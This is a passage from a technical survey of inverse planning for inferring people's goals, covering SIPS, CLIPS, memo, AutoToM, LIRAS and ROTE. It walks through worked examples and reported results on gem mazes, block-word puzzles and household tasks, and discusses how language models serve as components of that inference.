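The researchers also asked eight people to infer the agent's goal in ten gem-maze animations, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.51 for the privileged baseline. In one animation, the agent picks up a key, leaves, then goes back for a second key, which it needs only for the blue gem. People switched to blue when it turned back, as SIPS did. The baseline kept a high probability on the yellow gem because the softmax agent it assumes quite often takes a step and undoes it. This was a small pilot, but Alanqary and colleagues later found similar agreement between people and a related model in somewhat larger groups.

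In a second test, five people produced 30 paths each, and the researchers scored the inferences against these people's true goals instead of onlookers' ratings. With three quarters of a path visible, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the gem maze and 73 percent in the block puzzle. Guessing would have scored 33 and 20 percent, respectively.

For comparison, SIPS scored 73 and 87 percent on simulated agents that planned exactly as it assumed. In the maze, it did slightly better on people than on the agents it was designed for. This may be because the people planned better, since SIPS also did better in the maze on agents that took optimal routes (80 percent) or had a more accurate sense of distance (90 percent). Its worst result was 43 percent, on block-stacking agents that judged their progress only by counting the parts of the goal still missing. This is partly because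 such agents behave so erratically that any observer would struggle.

These results are more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's theorems about misspecification, but the problems are much easier. The observer had to choose from a list of three or five goals that included the true one.

### From twenty goals to hundreds

Tan Zhi-Xuan continued the work in a doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025). According to its abstract, SIPS now runs faster than real time and handles hundreds of possible goals. Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* reports speeds of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, and 13.3 milliseconds per step in a gem maze. It also reports that SIPS is 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning. The 2020 results work out to a speed-up of 15 to 180 times on the three larger problems, so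 the higher range presumably reflects later code.

The newer version also changes the model of the agent. The agent estimates the eventual cost of each action, improves the estimates with a search that is still limited, and then chooses by the softmax rule, so its actions are random again. The computation exact inference needs is proportional to the product of the number of goals, the search budget and the number of steps. With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 12 steps, it takes 960,000 units of search, most of them for goals that no observer would consider.

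Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, therefore had their model check only some of the possible goals. They returned to the block puzzle but allowed any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which gave 145 to 807 possible words. Their observer model proposes words based on the letters already stacked, as a phone completes a word, and then tests them by inverse planning.

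If the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", the guessing program may suggest "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" is still a good guess based on the letters alone. But inverse planning gives that move a low likelihood, because someone who wanted "pink" would be unlikely to cover the "p". The next round of resampling will probably remove "pink".

At each step the observer adds new guesses, updates the weights of the old ones and cuts the set back to a fixed size. It also divides each new guess's weight by the probability that the guessing program would suggest it. Otherwise, guesses the program suggests more often would count for more, regardless of what the agent did. If the program suggests "pink" four times as often as "wink", each copy of "pink" counts a quarter as much as a copy of "wink", other things being equal.

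The researchers ran every method on the same laptop with 16 block-stacking sequences. These are the results for the faster of two planner settings.

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over every word | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| 2 hypotheses | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| 20 hypotheses | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| 50 hypotheses | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
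| 50 guesses, no inverse planning | 0.003 | 0.146 | 0.035 |

The probabilities are low because they include the early steps, when the blocks could still spell many different words. With a more thorough planner, the probability rose to 0.186 for exact inference, which took 38 seconds per action, and to about 0.20 for the approximate method, which took between 0.3 and 4.7 seconds per action.

Surprisingly, the approximate method scored at least as well as the exact one. The exact method correctly computes what follows from the model's assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong. The approximate method's guesses may add useful information the model lacks about how people stack words. The difference may also not hold up elsewhere, because the test used only 16 sequences, which the researchers chose to produce particular patterns.

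A hundred people played the same game and typed their guesses. The researchers measured how much each method's distribution of guesses overlapped with the participants', on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with two hypotheses came closest, at 0.35, against 0.31 for exact inference. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44. People clearly used some inverse planning, because they beat the pure guessing program on sequences in which a tempting word didn't explain the agent's moves. The evidence that people keep about two hypotheses in mind is weaker, because the overlap scores were so close.

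### What approximation does to the posterior

The variation between runs, shown in the last column of the table, matters most to anyone relying on one of these probabilities, because an assistant usually acts on a single run. With two hypotheses, the probability of the true word averaged 0.177 but typically varied by more than that between runs, so the same program can give very different answers for the same actions. Adding hypotheses hardly changed the average but made a single run much more dependable.

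Consider again the assistant that brings the walker lunch, which is worth 3 if it is the walker's favourite and 1 if it isn't. Suppose asking first costs 0.5. The assistant should then ask whenever the probability of the favourite is below 0.75. Suppose also that the exact posterior for the café is 0.6, so it should ask. If it draws just two hypotheses from that posterior, both will be "café" 36 percent of the time. It will then see a probability of 1 and bring café food without asking. With 50 draws, the estimate exceeds 0.75 only about 1 percent of the time. (Real systems draw and weight their hypotheses in more complicated ways, but the danger is the same.)

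A goal missing from the set has a probability of exactly zero, however well it fits the evidence. If a guessing program has a 5 percent chance of suggesting a certain goal on each guess, the chance that it never suggests that goal is 90 percent after 2 guesses, 36 percent after 20 and 8 percent after 50. A reader who sees a zero can't tell from the number alone whether the evidence ruled out the goal or the program never suggested it.

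In one of the block sequences, the true word was "chump", but the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth step. The version with two hypotheses mostly missed it until the twelfth and last step, as did most of the people. "Chump" had a lower prior probability than the alternatives, and exact inference recovered from that once the evidence came in, but a program can't update the probability of a word it never proposes.

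Such errors favour common goals, so they don't cancel out across people. An ordinary goal will be on the list early, but someone with an unusual goal may get confident help with the wrong task until they have nearly finished.

An operator can easily detect part of the problem by running the inference several times with different random numbers. If the answers differ, the set is too small. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the set is large enough, because every run may use the same guessing program. If that program rarely proposes "chump", the runs can all return "jump".

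### Checking every hypothesis at once

Checking the whole list avoids these sampling errors, so some researchers have tried to make exhaustive checking fast enough. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a language called memo that does this with *array programs*, which apply the same operation to every cell of a large table.

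The nine hypotheses about the hungry student and the food trucks form such a table. The prior fills a three-by-three grid, and the likelihood of the student's walk fills another. Multiplying the two grids cell by cell and rescaling gives the posterior. No cell depends on another's result, so a graphics processor can multiply thousands of cells at once.

This is especially useful when people reason about each other. If Alice might hold any of 10 beliefs, attribute any of 10 to Bob, and think that Bob attributes any of 10 to Carol, the program has 1,000 combinations to consider. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* describes older models of this kind that took days to return results.

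The documentation for the memo language reports speed-ups of 3,000 times or more and programs a third as long. The 3,000 figure comes from particular models that its developers have seen, not from an average over a fixed set of tests. According to memo's package page, a POMDP solver takes 15 lines and runs as fast as a hand-optimised one of 200 lines. By MIT's count, researchers at nine universities use the language. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra and Chen, 2026) explains that memo also rejects some programs that contradict ordinary ideas about minds.

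However, memo can only handle a finite list of possibilities. The modeller has to choose how finely to divide a continuous quantity such as α, or how many programs to keep from an infinite set (the million shortest, for example). Its documentation recommends Gen for particle filters, the family of methods that includes SIPS. GenJAX, a newer system by Saurous, Lew and colleagues, brings array computation to inference algorithms that users write themselves, so modellers have less need to choose between fast hardware and selective search.

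### More states, more goals and unlisted goals

"Does it scale?" has a different answer depending on what grows.

Of these problems, SIPS handles a large number of states best. In the server puzzle, it visited only about 13,000 of the 10^30 states. Graphics processors help less with this problem, because the tables still have to fit in memory. But before SIPS can run, someone must describe the world in a formal planning language, listing each action with its conditions and effects. The 2020 tests also covered only worlds in which actions have certain effects and the agent chooses from a finite set of them. A kitchen is not much like that, since pans boil over and a hand can move in infinitely many ways.

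Inference can handle more goals, up to a point. SIPS can now consider hundreds of words as possible goals in under a second per action, and memo can check a million simple hypotheses. But the number of possible goals grows exponentially when each goal is a combination of wishes. If a person has 10 independent yes-or-no wishes for a dinner, there are 1,024 possible goals, and with 30 wishes there are more than a billion. Exhaustive methods soon can't keep up, so the observer needs a way to guess which combinations to consider.

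Inferring goals outside a predefined set remains mostly unsolved. The block-word observer never has to enumerate its 807 words, but it can only infer words in its dictionary. If the player is spelling a friend's surname or sorting the blocks by colour, the observer will still return probabilities for English words. *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025), a research proposal, lists open-ended goal inference across domains as a first-year task, with a web assistant and a video-game partner to follow.

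Researchers who favour other methods still consider inverse planning too slow. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) says it requires a lot of computation at the time of use. *MindZero* (2026) attributes the slowness to the infinite number of hypotheses and the planning needed to test each one, and trains a neural network to produce hypotheses and their probabilities directly. These criticisms don't apply to the gem maze, where inference takes 13 milliseconds per step, but they are fairer for everyday settings, where nobody has written down the goals.

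The guesses in the block puzzle came from statistics about which letters go together. To guess goals in a kitchen, an observer would need to know that boiled water often leads to tea and that dough often leads to a pie. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues suggest extracting this kind of knowledge from language models.

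## Language models as components of the inference

Language models can make a fair guess at what someone boiling water will do next, or how they would ask for a teabag, because their training text includes many recipes, chores and conversations. Nobody could write all of this everyday knowledge into a program by hand, so several research groups write the program's structure themselves and have a language model supply one part. That part may be the probability that a person with a given plan would say a given sentence, the list of things the person could have done instead, or a prediction of what a person with a given goal would do.

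Ying and colleagues also used a language model in their gem mazes, but mainly to translate an onlooker's question into a formula. A bad translation makes the system answer the wrong question but doesn't change the posterior over goals. In the systems below, the language model's output does change the posterior.

### Requests as evidence about a plan

Suppose a player in a gem maze asks a robot helper, "Can you pass me the red key?", and the maze contains three red keys. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built a system called CLIPS to handle requests like this, and describe it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS treats both the player's words and the player's moves as effects of the player's goal. Its model of the player has five steps.

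1. The player wants one of four gems, each equally likely.
2. The player makes a *joint plan*, which covers the robot's moves as well as the player's own. The softmax rule makes cheap ways of reaching the gem more probable than expensive ones.
3. The program runs the plan forward and keeps only the *salient* actions, the ones people tend to mention. In the mazes these are picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door.
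4. The player chooses up to three salient actions at random and combines them into a command, such as `(handover you me key1) where (iscolor key1 red)`.
5. A language model turns the command into an English sentence, guided by 18 examples of commands with matching sentences.

To infer the goal, the robot runs this model in reverse. It multiplies the weight of each goal by the probability of the player's moves and by the probability of the sentence, which is:

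P(sentence | plan) = Σ P(sentence | command) × P(command | plan)

The sum covers every command the plan could have produced. The language model supplies P(sentence | command), and the researchers' code supplies everything else. The robot leaves its own moves out of the evidence, because the player didn't choose them.

The language model isn't given the maze. The command doesn't name a particular key either, because the program replaces each object's name with a variable and a description. The language model therefore gives the request the same score whichever red key the plan involves, so the program has to use the player's moves to tell the three keys apart.

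| Gem | Key the robot should pass | Likelihood of the sentence | Likelihood of the moves | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Red key 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Red | Red key 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Green | Red key 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blue | A blue key | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The yellow, red and green gems would tie at 0.33 with the sentence alone, and yellow and blue would tie at 0.44 with the moves alone. Only the two together favour the yellow gem, and therefore key 2. CLIPS reached the same conclusion in the test problem that this example imitates.

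The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = Σ P(goal) × cost of reaching that goal after the action

This usually, but not always, means helping with the most probable goal. In another maze, the player asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. Suppose the player wants the blue gem with probability 0.66 and the green gem with probability 0.34. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, at a cost of 10, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach, which is assigned a cost of 50. Door 3 leads to either gem at a cost of 12. The expected cost is 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 50 = 23.6 for door 2 and 12 for door 3, so the robot should unlock door 3. CLIPS did so in the real test. Tan and colleagues also tried a robot that helps with a single goal drawn at random from the posterior, and it unlocked door 2 about two thirds of the time.

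The cost rule assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is to reveal the goal, so a CLIPS robot has no reason to ask "Which one?" Tan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work.

### How well CLIPS works

Tan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems. In one household problem, someone puts three plates on the table and asks for the forks and knives, and the robot has to infer that it should bring three of each. For the mazes, 100 people each judged 15 problems, choosing the gems the player probably wanted and the keys or doors the robot should deal with. In the table of maze results, "correct help" is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were correct.

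| Method | Probability of the true gem | Correct help | Correlation with people's goal judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Sentence only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | |

In the household problems, which had 6 to 12 possible goals, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 with sentences only and 0.25 with moves only. In the mazes, a robot that took requests literally also did badly. At most 65 percent of the keys and doors it chose were right, partly because players sometimes asked for one key when they needed two. CLIPS brought both keys in those cases.

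These results show that words and actions together reveal much more than either does alone, at least when the player behaves roughly as the model assumes. The researchers wrote the requests, and the robot helped a simulated player that followed a joint plan. Real people may plan less carefully for both themselves and the robot. In one maze, the player took an inefficient route to the true goal, and CLIPS inferred the wrong gem and confidently helped the player toward it.

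Most of CLIPS is readable. An inspector can look up the costs, the list of salient actions and the probability of each command. If the robot brings the wrong key, the inspector can check whether the error came from the planner's evaluation of the route or the language model's scoring of the sentence. The language model is opaque, but some of its errors cancel out. If the player uses an odd phrase and the language model gives it the same low probability after every command, the phrase doesn't change the posterior, because only the ratios between scores matter. It does harm only if the language model associates it with the wrong command.

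The language model is the opaque part of the system, and an outside supplier can also withdraw it. Tan and colleagues used an OpenAI model called curie for the mazes, and OpenAI had shut it down by January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the results exactly. The researchers had deliberately chosen models without chat training, because chat training tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident. A replacement could therefore give different posteriors even if it writes better English.

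CLIPS also checks every possible goal and command, so it works only when there are few of them. For larger sets, Tan and colleagues suggest sampling the hypotheses, as Sequential Inverse Plan Search does.

### What newer language models can do alone

GPT-4V's score is now only of historical interest. The model dates from 2023 and was given a single still image of each maze. It made up labels for some of the keys and treated a request for a red key as a sign that the player wanted the red gem.

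Later models do much better when they get the maze as text. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted 16 of the CLIPS mazes into 20 scenarios, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. GPT-4o identified the player's intention in 85 percent of the scenarios when its prompt included seven worked examples, and in 50 percent with a simpler prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80 percent with the worked examples and 60 percent with the simpler prompt. The 52 student participants scored 80 percent. These results don't show whether the language models beat CLIPS, because its 0.74 is an average probability on a different set of instructions.

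Those models are old too, and nobody seems to have published results for a current model on these mazes. The closest recent tests cover parts of the same task. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a formal description of a small world, a list of about 14 possible goals and some of a silent agent's actions. They compared the models with a symbolic method that finds the actions each goal requires and counts how many the agent has already taken. The table shows how often each method's answer included the true goal.

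| Share of actions visible | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Symbolic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 67% | 45% |
| 30% | 37% | 69% | 59% |
| 100% | 79% | 97% | 99% |

An answer could name several tied goals, which inflates the language models' scores in the top row. GPT-5.4 named 4.6 goals on average with a tenth of the actions visible and 2.0 with three tenths, so its score fell as it named fewer goals. But GPT-OSS, a small open model, nearly matched the symbolic method once it had all the evidence, so not all language models share the weakness. The prompt also required the scores before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't improve them.

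In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tested requests and actions together in 400 household scenes described in text. GPT-5 found the right object about 82 percent of the time when the request was literal, but 18 percent of the time when it had to infer the person's goal from earlier actions. At the two hardest levels it succeeded 7 or 8 percent of the time, though one of those levels contains requests that nobody could fully resolve without knowing the person's tastes. Adding computer-generated descriptions and pictures of each step made no measurable difference.

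Language models seem to fill gaps in instructions easily. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models interpreted incomplete building instructions as a cooperative speaker would mean them 98, 92 and 89 percent of the time, respectively.

These results favour using a language model to handle phrasing and a planner to work out what a series of moves implies, as CLIPS does. Language models are strong at the first task and have been less reliable at the second. The case for this division could weaken quickly, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 are no longer the best models available. A fair test would run a current model and CLIPS on the same problems with the same scoring.

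### Listing what people could have done

The softmax rule needs a list of the actions a person could have taken. That list is short and obvious in a maze, but someone has to think of the alternatives when two people share a burrito at a food truck.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, gave this job to a language model. They wanted to explain how onlookers work out whether two people are close. Their program treats the pair as a single agent that chooses by softmax, with this utility:

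U = w₁ × desire × satisfaction − w₂ × effort − w₃ × risk × (1 − intimacy)^c

Satisfaction is how fully the action gets the pair what they want. Risk is how much it exposes them to each other, for example through saliva. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest, so a risky action causes less discomfort between close people. The researchers estimated the weights and the exponent c from participants' answers.

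For each story, the language model Llama 3.3 lists alternatives to what the pair did, usually two to four. It then rates every action from 0 to 6 for satisfaction, effort and risk. The rest is ordinary Bayesian inference over a grid of possible values for whatever the onlooker doesn't know.

An example shows how strongly the inference can depend on the list of alternatives. Suppose two hungry people bite from the same burrito. They could also have fetched a knife and cut it in half, or left without eating. Eating has a utility of 3, and the discomfort of sharing bites subtracts 3 × (1 − intimacy). Fetching a knife subtracts 1 if it is nearby and 4 if it is far away. The pair are either colleagues, with an intimacy of 0.1, or a couple, with an intimacy of 0.9, and the two possibilities have equal prior probability. The numbers are again illustrative.

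| Situation | Chance that colleagues share bites | Chance that a couple shares bites | Posterior for a couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife nearby | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Knife far away | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Knife nearby, but missing from the list | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Sharing bites is weaker evidence of a romance when the knife is far away, because even colleagues might not bother to fetch it. If the language model leaves the knife out of its list of options, the program's conclusion is nearly the same as if there were no knife within reach. The error doesn't show in the equation. A reader can catch it in the list, which is in plain English, but only by thinking of the missing option independently. The ratings are harder to check, because the program doesn't include a reason why an action got a 4 for risk and not a 2.

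Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read 16 stories about sharing food or 16 about other kinds of exposure, such as sharing earbuds, sleeping under one blanket or lending an unlocked phone. In each story, two people either declined to share, made an extra effort to share at a safer distance, or shared directly. Participants rated a detail the story had left out, both before and after learning what the pair did. Depending on the experiment, this detail was how much the pair wanted the item, how close they were, or how hard the safer option would have been.

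People's answers followed the pattern in the example. Sharing directly was weaker evidence of closeness when the pair badly wanted the food or when the safer option was difficult. It was stronger evidence that they wanted the food when their relationship was formal, because they had more discomfort to overcome.

The table compares the full model with two reduced versions, a "vanilla" version that leaves out discomfort and one that keeps only discomfort. It shows how much better the full model predicted participants' answers to stories it hadn't been fitted to. Gains are in log-likelihood per participant, so a gain of 1 means that the full model made a typical participant's answers about 2.7 times as probable as the reduced version did.

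| Experiment | What participants inferred | Gain over vanilla | Same, as preregistered | Gain over discomfort only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, food | Desire | 0.08 | 0.11 | 3.30 |
| 1b, food | Desire and effort | 0.34 | −0.03 | 5.74 |
| 2a, food | Closeness | 4.48 | 4.33 | 0.08 |
| 2b, food | Closeness and effort | 2.57 | 2.55 | 3.11 |
| 3a, other | Desire and effort | 0.15 | −0.03 | 4.30 |
| 3b, other | Closeness and effort | 2.21 | 2.12 | 1.77 |

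The full model's largest gains follow partly from how the reduced versions are defined. The vanilla version has no variable for closeness, so it can't infer closeness from an action, and the discomfort-only version can't infer desire for the same reason. In experiment 2a, where both the full model and the discomfort-only version could infer closeness, they performed almost equally well. Experiments 2b and 3b give the best evidence for combining all three terms, since the full model clearly outperformed both reduced versions there.

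Chen and colleagues also changed their analysis after seeing the data. After examining the model's errors, they made it give extra weight to some of the listed options when the observed action is surprising. Without this change, under the preregistered analysis, the full model has no clear advantage over the vanilla one in experiments 1b and 3a. They had also planned to use log-likelihood as the main measure, but led with correlations, which were about 0.99 for the full model. Those correlations compare averages over 16 stories and many participants, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals.

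The study also did not check whether onlookers would think of the same options that the language model produced. The model was prompted to answer as an ordinary American adult, so its risk ratings would be wrong in places where colleagues routinely eat from one dish, even if the equation were right. Someone adapting the program to such a place could keep the equation but would need a language model or human ratings that fit the local customs.

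### Predicting what people will do

CLIPS and the relationships model keep the softmax rule, so a written formula still determines how goals lead to actions. Other systems also use the language model to predict actions from goals, usually because no planner is available or planning takes too long. *MindZero*, for instance, trains its network with action likelihoods from a planner in a grid world and from a language model in household scenes. It also found that language models alone were not enough in either setting.

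In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a language model in this way for a robot arm that builds a small structure with a person. They take turns placing nine coloured pieces, and each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The robot considers four pictures the person might have and updates the probability of each as follows.

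1. For each picture, the language model predicts what a person with that picture would do.
2. The language model compares these predictions with what the person has done so far and scores the match.
3. The score takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

A softmax model would have required the robot to solve a planning problem for each picture. The language model, GPT-5.4 nano, also plans the robot's moves and handles the conversation, and ordinary code rejects physically impossible moves.

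Five graduate students tried the robot in a pilot study. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full system and 6.4 when the robot didn't estimate their picture. Their trust scores averaged 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 with the full system and 81.1 without the estimate. A third robot, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, frustrated four of the five so much that they gave up. In the full system, the average probability of the correct picture started at 0.25 and rose at each of the two updates.

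With five people, a difference of 1.2 steps is only weak evidence that inferring the goal helps. The study also didn't compare the language model's likelihoods with a planner's, so it can't show how much accuracy the robot gave up for speed.

The robot's beliefs, the predicted actions and the rules of physics are still easy to read, but the account of why a person with a certain picture would place a certain piece is now opaque. The program has no α to lower for a clumsy partner and no penalty per move to dispute. An inspector who thinks the robot expects too much skill from a beginner can reword the prompt, but can't be sure that the new wording changes only that expectation.

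Using match scores as likelihoods can also distort the posterior. Under each goal, the likelihoods of all the actions a person could take should add up to 1, but a language model's scores may not. Suppose there are four possible actions. Under a specific goal, the observed action scores 0.9 and the others score 0.1 each. Under a vague goal, all four score 0.8. With equal priors and raw scores, the specific goal gets a posterior of 0.9 / 1.7 = 0.53. If the program first rescales each goal's scores to add up to 1, the observed action has a likelihood of 0.75 under the specific goal and 0.25 under the vague one, so the specific goal's posterior is 0.75. Raw scores therefore give too much weight to goals that seem compatible with almost any action.

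*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) includes the rescaling step. Its language model estimates how likely each action is under each hypothesis, and ordinary code applies Bayes' rule. The paper also tests a version in which the language model does the arithmetic, so a reader would have to recheck even the multiplication. *AutoToM* (2025) gets a cruder estimate by asking the language model whether an action is likely or not, given a goal and a belief.

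When a language model supplies the likelihood, an inspector can recover some of the lost inspectability by querying the model on every case. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) did this for a small world of containers, with 9 possible beliefs, 3 desires and 9 states of the world. For each of the 243 combinations, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container the person would open and read the probability of each answer from the model's next-word probabilities. The table of results can reveal predictions that make no sense, such as a person opening a container they believe is empty. It doesn't explain those predictions, and a building task with open-ended conversation has far too many cases to list.

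## Language models that write the model of the person

In every program described so far, an expert built the model of the person by hand. For the food trucks, researchers decided that tastes, beliefs and lines of sight mattered, and they drew the map. For the gem mazes, they wrote down what each key and door does. CLIPS lets a language model supply some of the probabilities, but people still chose the structure. If the rules changed so that a player could use the same key twice, someone would have to rewrite the code.

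Three systems from 2025 use a language model to build much of the model of a person. In AutoToM, the language model chooses which mental states to include. In LIRAS, it writes the rules of the world and a list of possible goals and beliefs, which a planner then uses. In ROTE, it writes short programs that imitate the person's behaviour and may or may not include a goal.

| | AutoToM | LIRAS | ROTE |
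|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A story and a question | A description, a question and pictures | A record of what someone saw and did |
| What the language model writes | Hidden variables, their links and possible values | Rules of the world, possible goals and beliefs | Python programs |
| Source of an action's likelihood | The language model's estimate | A planner and the softmax rule | Running the program, with a fixed error rate |
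| Output | Probabilities of the possible answers | Ratings of goals, beliefs, tastes or costs | Predicted next actions |

In all three, ordinary code does the Bayesian arithmetic, but only over hypotheses that the language model has supplied.

### Choosing which mental states to include

One of AutoToM's test stories is about a florist, Kavya, who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in an anniversary bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged, and AutoToM answers it as follows.

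1. The language model extracts the events, actions and remarks from the story and puts them in order.
2. It proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that might answer the question. For Kavya, these are what she observed and what she believes. At first it considers only the last step of the story.
3. It suggests a few values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that link them, such as the chance of a belief given an observation. The program drops values that look very unlikely.
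4. Ordinary code multiplies these probabilities and sums over the variables the question doesn't ask about.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program tries adding another variable, such as a goal, and keeps the one that helps most. If that isn't enough, it goes back one step in the story and tries again.

The program decides when to stop with this score:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

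Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for two equally likely ones. The first model of Kavya gives each answer a probability of 0.50, so it scores −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is below the required −0.693. The program then adds her goal and actions to the model. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged, so the probability that Kavya believes they are fresh rises to 0.97. This raises the score to −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, so the program stops.

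This score rises with confidence, even when the answer is wrong. With two possible answers and two hidden variables, AutoToM accepts its first model as soon as either answer reaches a probability of about 64 percent. In another story, a chef named Kofi puts peanut butter in a soup, and an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste. AutoToM assumed that Kofi had seen the tomato paste and inferred that he knew about it. A confident mistake like this doesn't trigger a revision. But AutoToM's explanation listed the assumption, so a user could object that nobody knows whether Kofi saw the paste. After that objection, the system recomputed and got the right answer.

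On five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 82 percent using GPT-4o, which averaged 63 percent on its own. The best reasoning model in the comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaged 74 percent. Much of AutoToM's lead over Gemini comes from MMToM-QA, questions about people searching for things at home, where AutoToM scored 83 percent and Gemini scored 54. On the other four sets, AutoToM averaged 82 percent and Gemini averaged 79.

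Revising the model seems to improve accuracy, which fell to 77 percent when the program kept its first choice of variables and to 73 percent when it always used a POMDP. Accuracy was 69 percent when the program used only the last step of each story and 78 percent when it used every step. Using every step also nearly doubled the number of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) per question, from 10,000 to 19,000. Even the ordinary version calls the language model about 27 times per question.

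AutoToM also guided a simulated helper that watched someone do household chores and tried to help them finish faster. Over 20 episodes, each run three times, the helper achieved a speed-up of 28 percent with AutoToM's inferences and 7 percent with GPT-4o's. Picking goals at random gave 6 percent, so GPT-4o's inferences helped only slightly more than random guesses. The researchers left out the reasoning models because they took more than a minute per step.

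### Turning a description into a world and a planner

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, give the language model a different job. Their system, LIRAS, translates a description into code for inverse planning. If the description says that each key opens one door of the same colour, the translation might look like this, in simplified form:

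```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?k - key ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (holding ?k) (locked ?d)
                     (same-colour ?k ?d))
  :effect (and (not (locked ?d))
               (not (holding ?k))))
```

The last line uses up the key. If the description says players can reuse keys, the language model only has to leave that line out.

It also writes the agent's settings, including the possible goals and starting beliefs, the rewards and costs, and what the agent can see. Every possibility starts equally likely. A version of the language model that accepts images then reads each picture one grid square at a time, and ordinary code works out which action led from each picture to the next. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the algorithm that follows a person by planning only a few steps ahead, then computes the posterior with the softmax rule.

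The food-truck experiment allows a rough comparison with the original hand-built model. The table shows correlations with people's ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| AutoToM, from captions | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| LIRAS, from pictures | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's o3, from pictures | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| LIRAS without its inference engine | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The studies didn't all use the same scenarios, so small differences between their results mean little. Automation still seems to have made LIRAS somewhat less accurate on desires, though not on beliefs. The bottom row gives a more informative comparison, in which the language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the same kind of code but then judged the student's beliefs and desires itself, without the inference engine. Having an explicit model hardly improved its judgments, so most of LIRAS's success here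 depends on the inference engine.

Ying and colleagues also asked 100 people to judge gem mazes under five sets of rules, with 20 people for each. LIRAS's correlations with their ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.79, about as high as the agreement between two halves of the participants. The larger model o3 did slightly better than LIRAS when keys opened doors of a different colour and when two players worked together, but its correlation fell to 0.52 when players could reuse keys. In one of those mazes, a player heads for a distant blue key. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted gem A would have started with the closer keys. If the key is reusable, it opens both doors on the way to gem A, so the two gems are about equally likely. People and LIRAS changed their judgments accordingly, but o3 didn't.

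LIRAS discards code that won't run and prompts the language model for another version. This catches syntax errors but not wrong rules. If the language model omitted the line that uses up the key, the code would still run, but the planner would solve a maze in which the key can be reused.

LIRAS still needs an expert. The researchers added a list of the possible actions and the size of the grid to each description, and their prompt included a tutorial and a worked example. LIRAS also works only in worlds made of separate squares and steps. Reading the pictures takes effort too, since each picture of a ten-by-ten maze has 100 squares. When the researchers tried AutoToM on the same pictures, the automatic captions were too inaccurate for it to reason from.

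### Writing a routine instead of a goal

A driver can predict that someone waiting at a pedestrian crossing will probably walk when the light turns green, without knowing where the person is going. *Modeling Others’ Minds as Code* introduces ROTE, a method based on this idea. A language model takes a record of what someone saw and did, then writes many short Python programs that could have produced those actions. ROTE weights the programs using Bayes' rule and runs the highest-weighted ones to predict what the person will do next.

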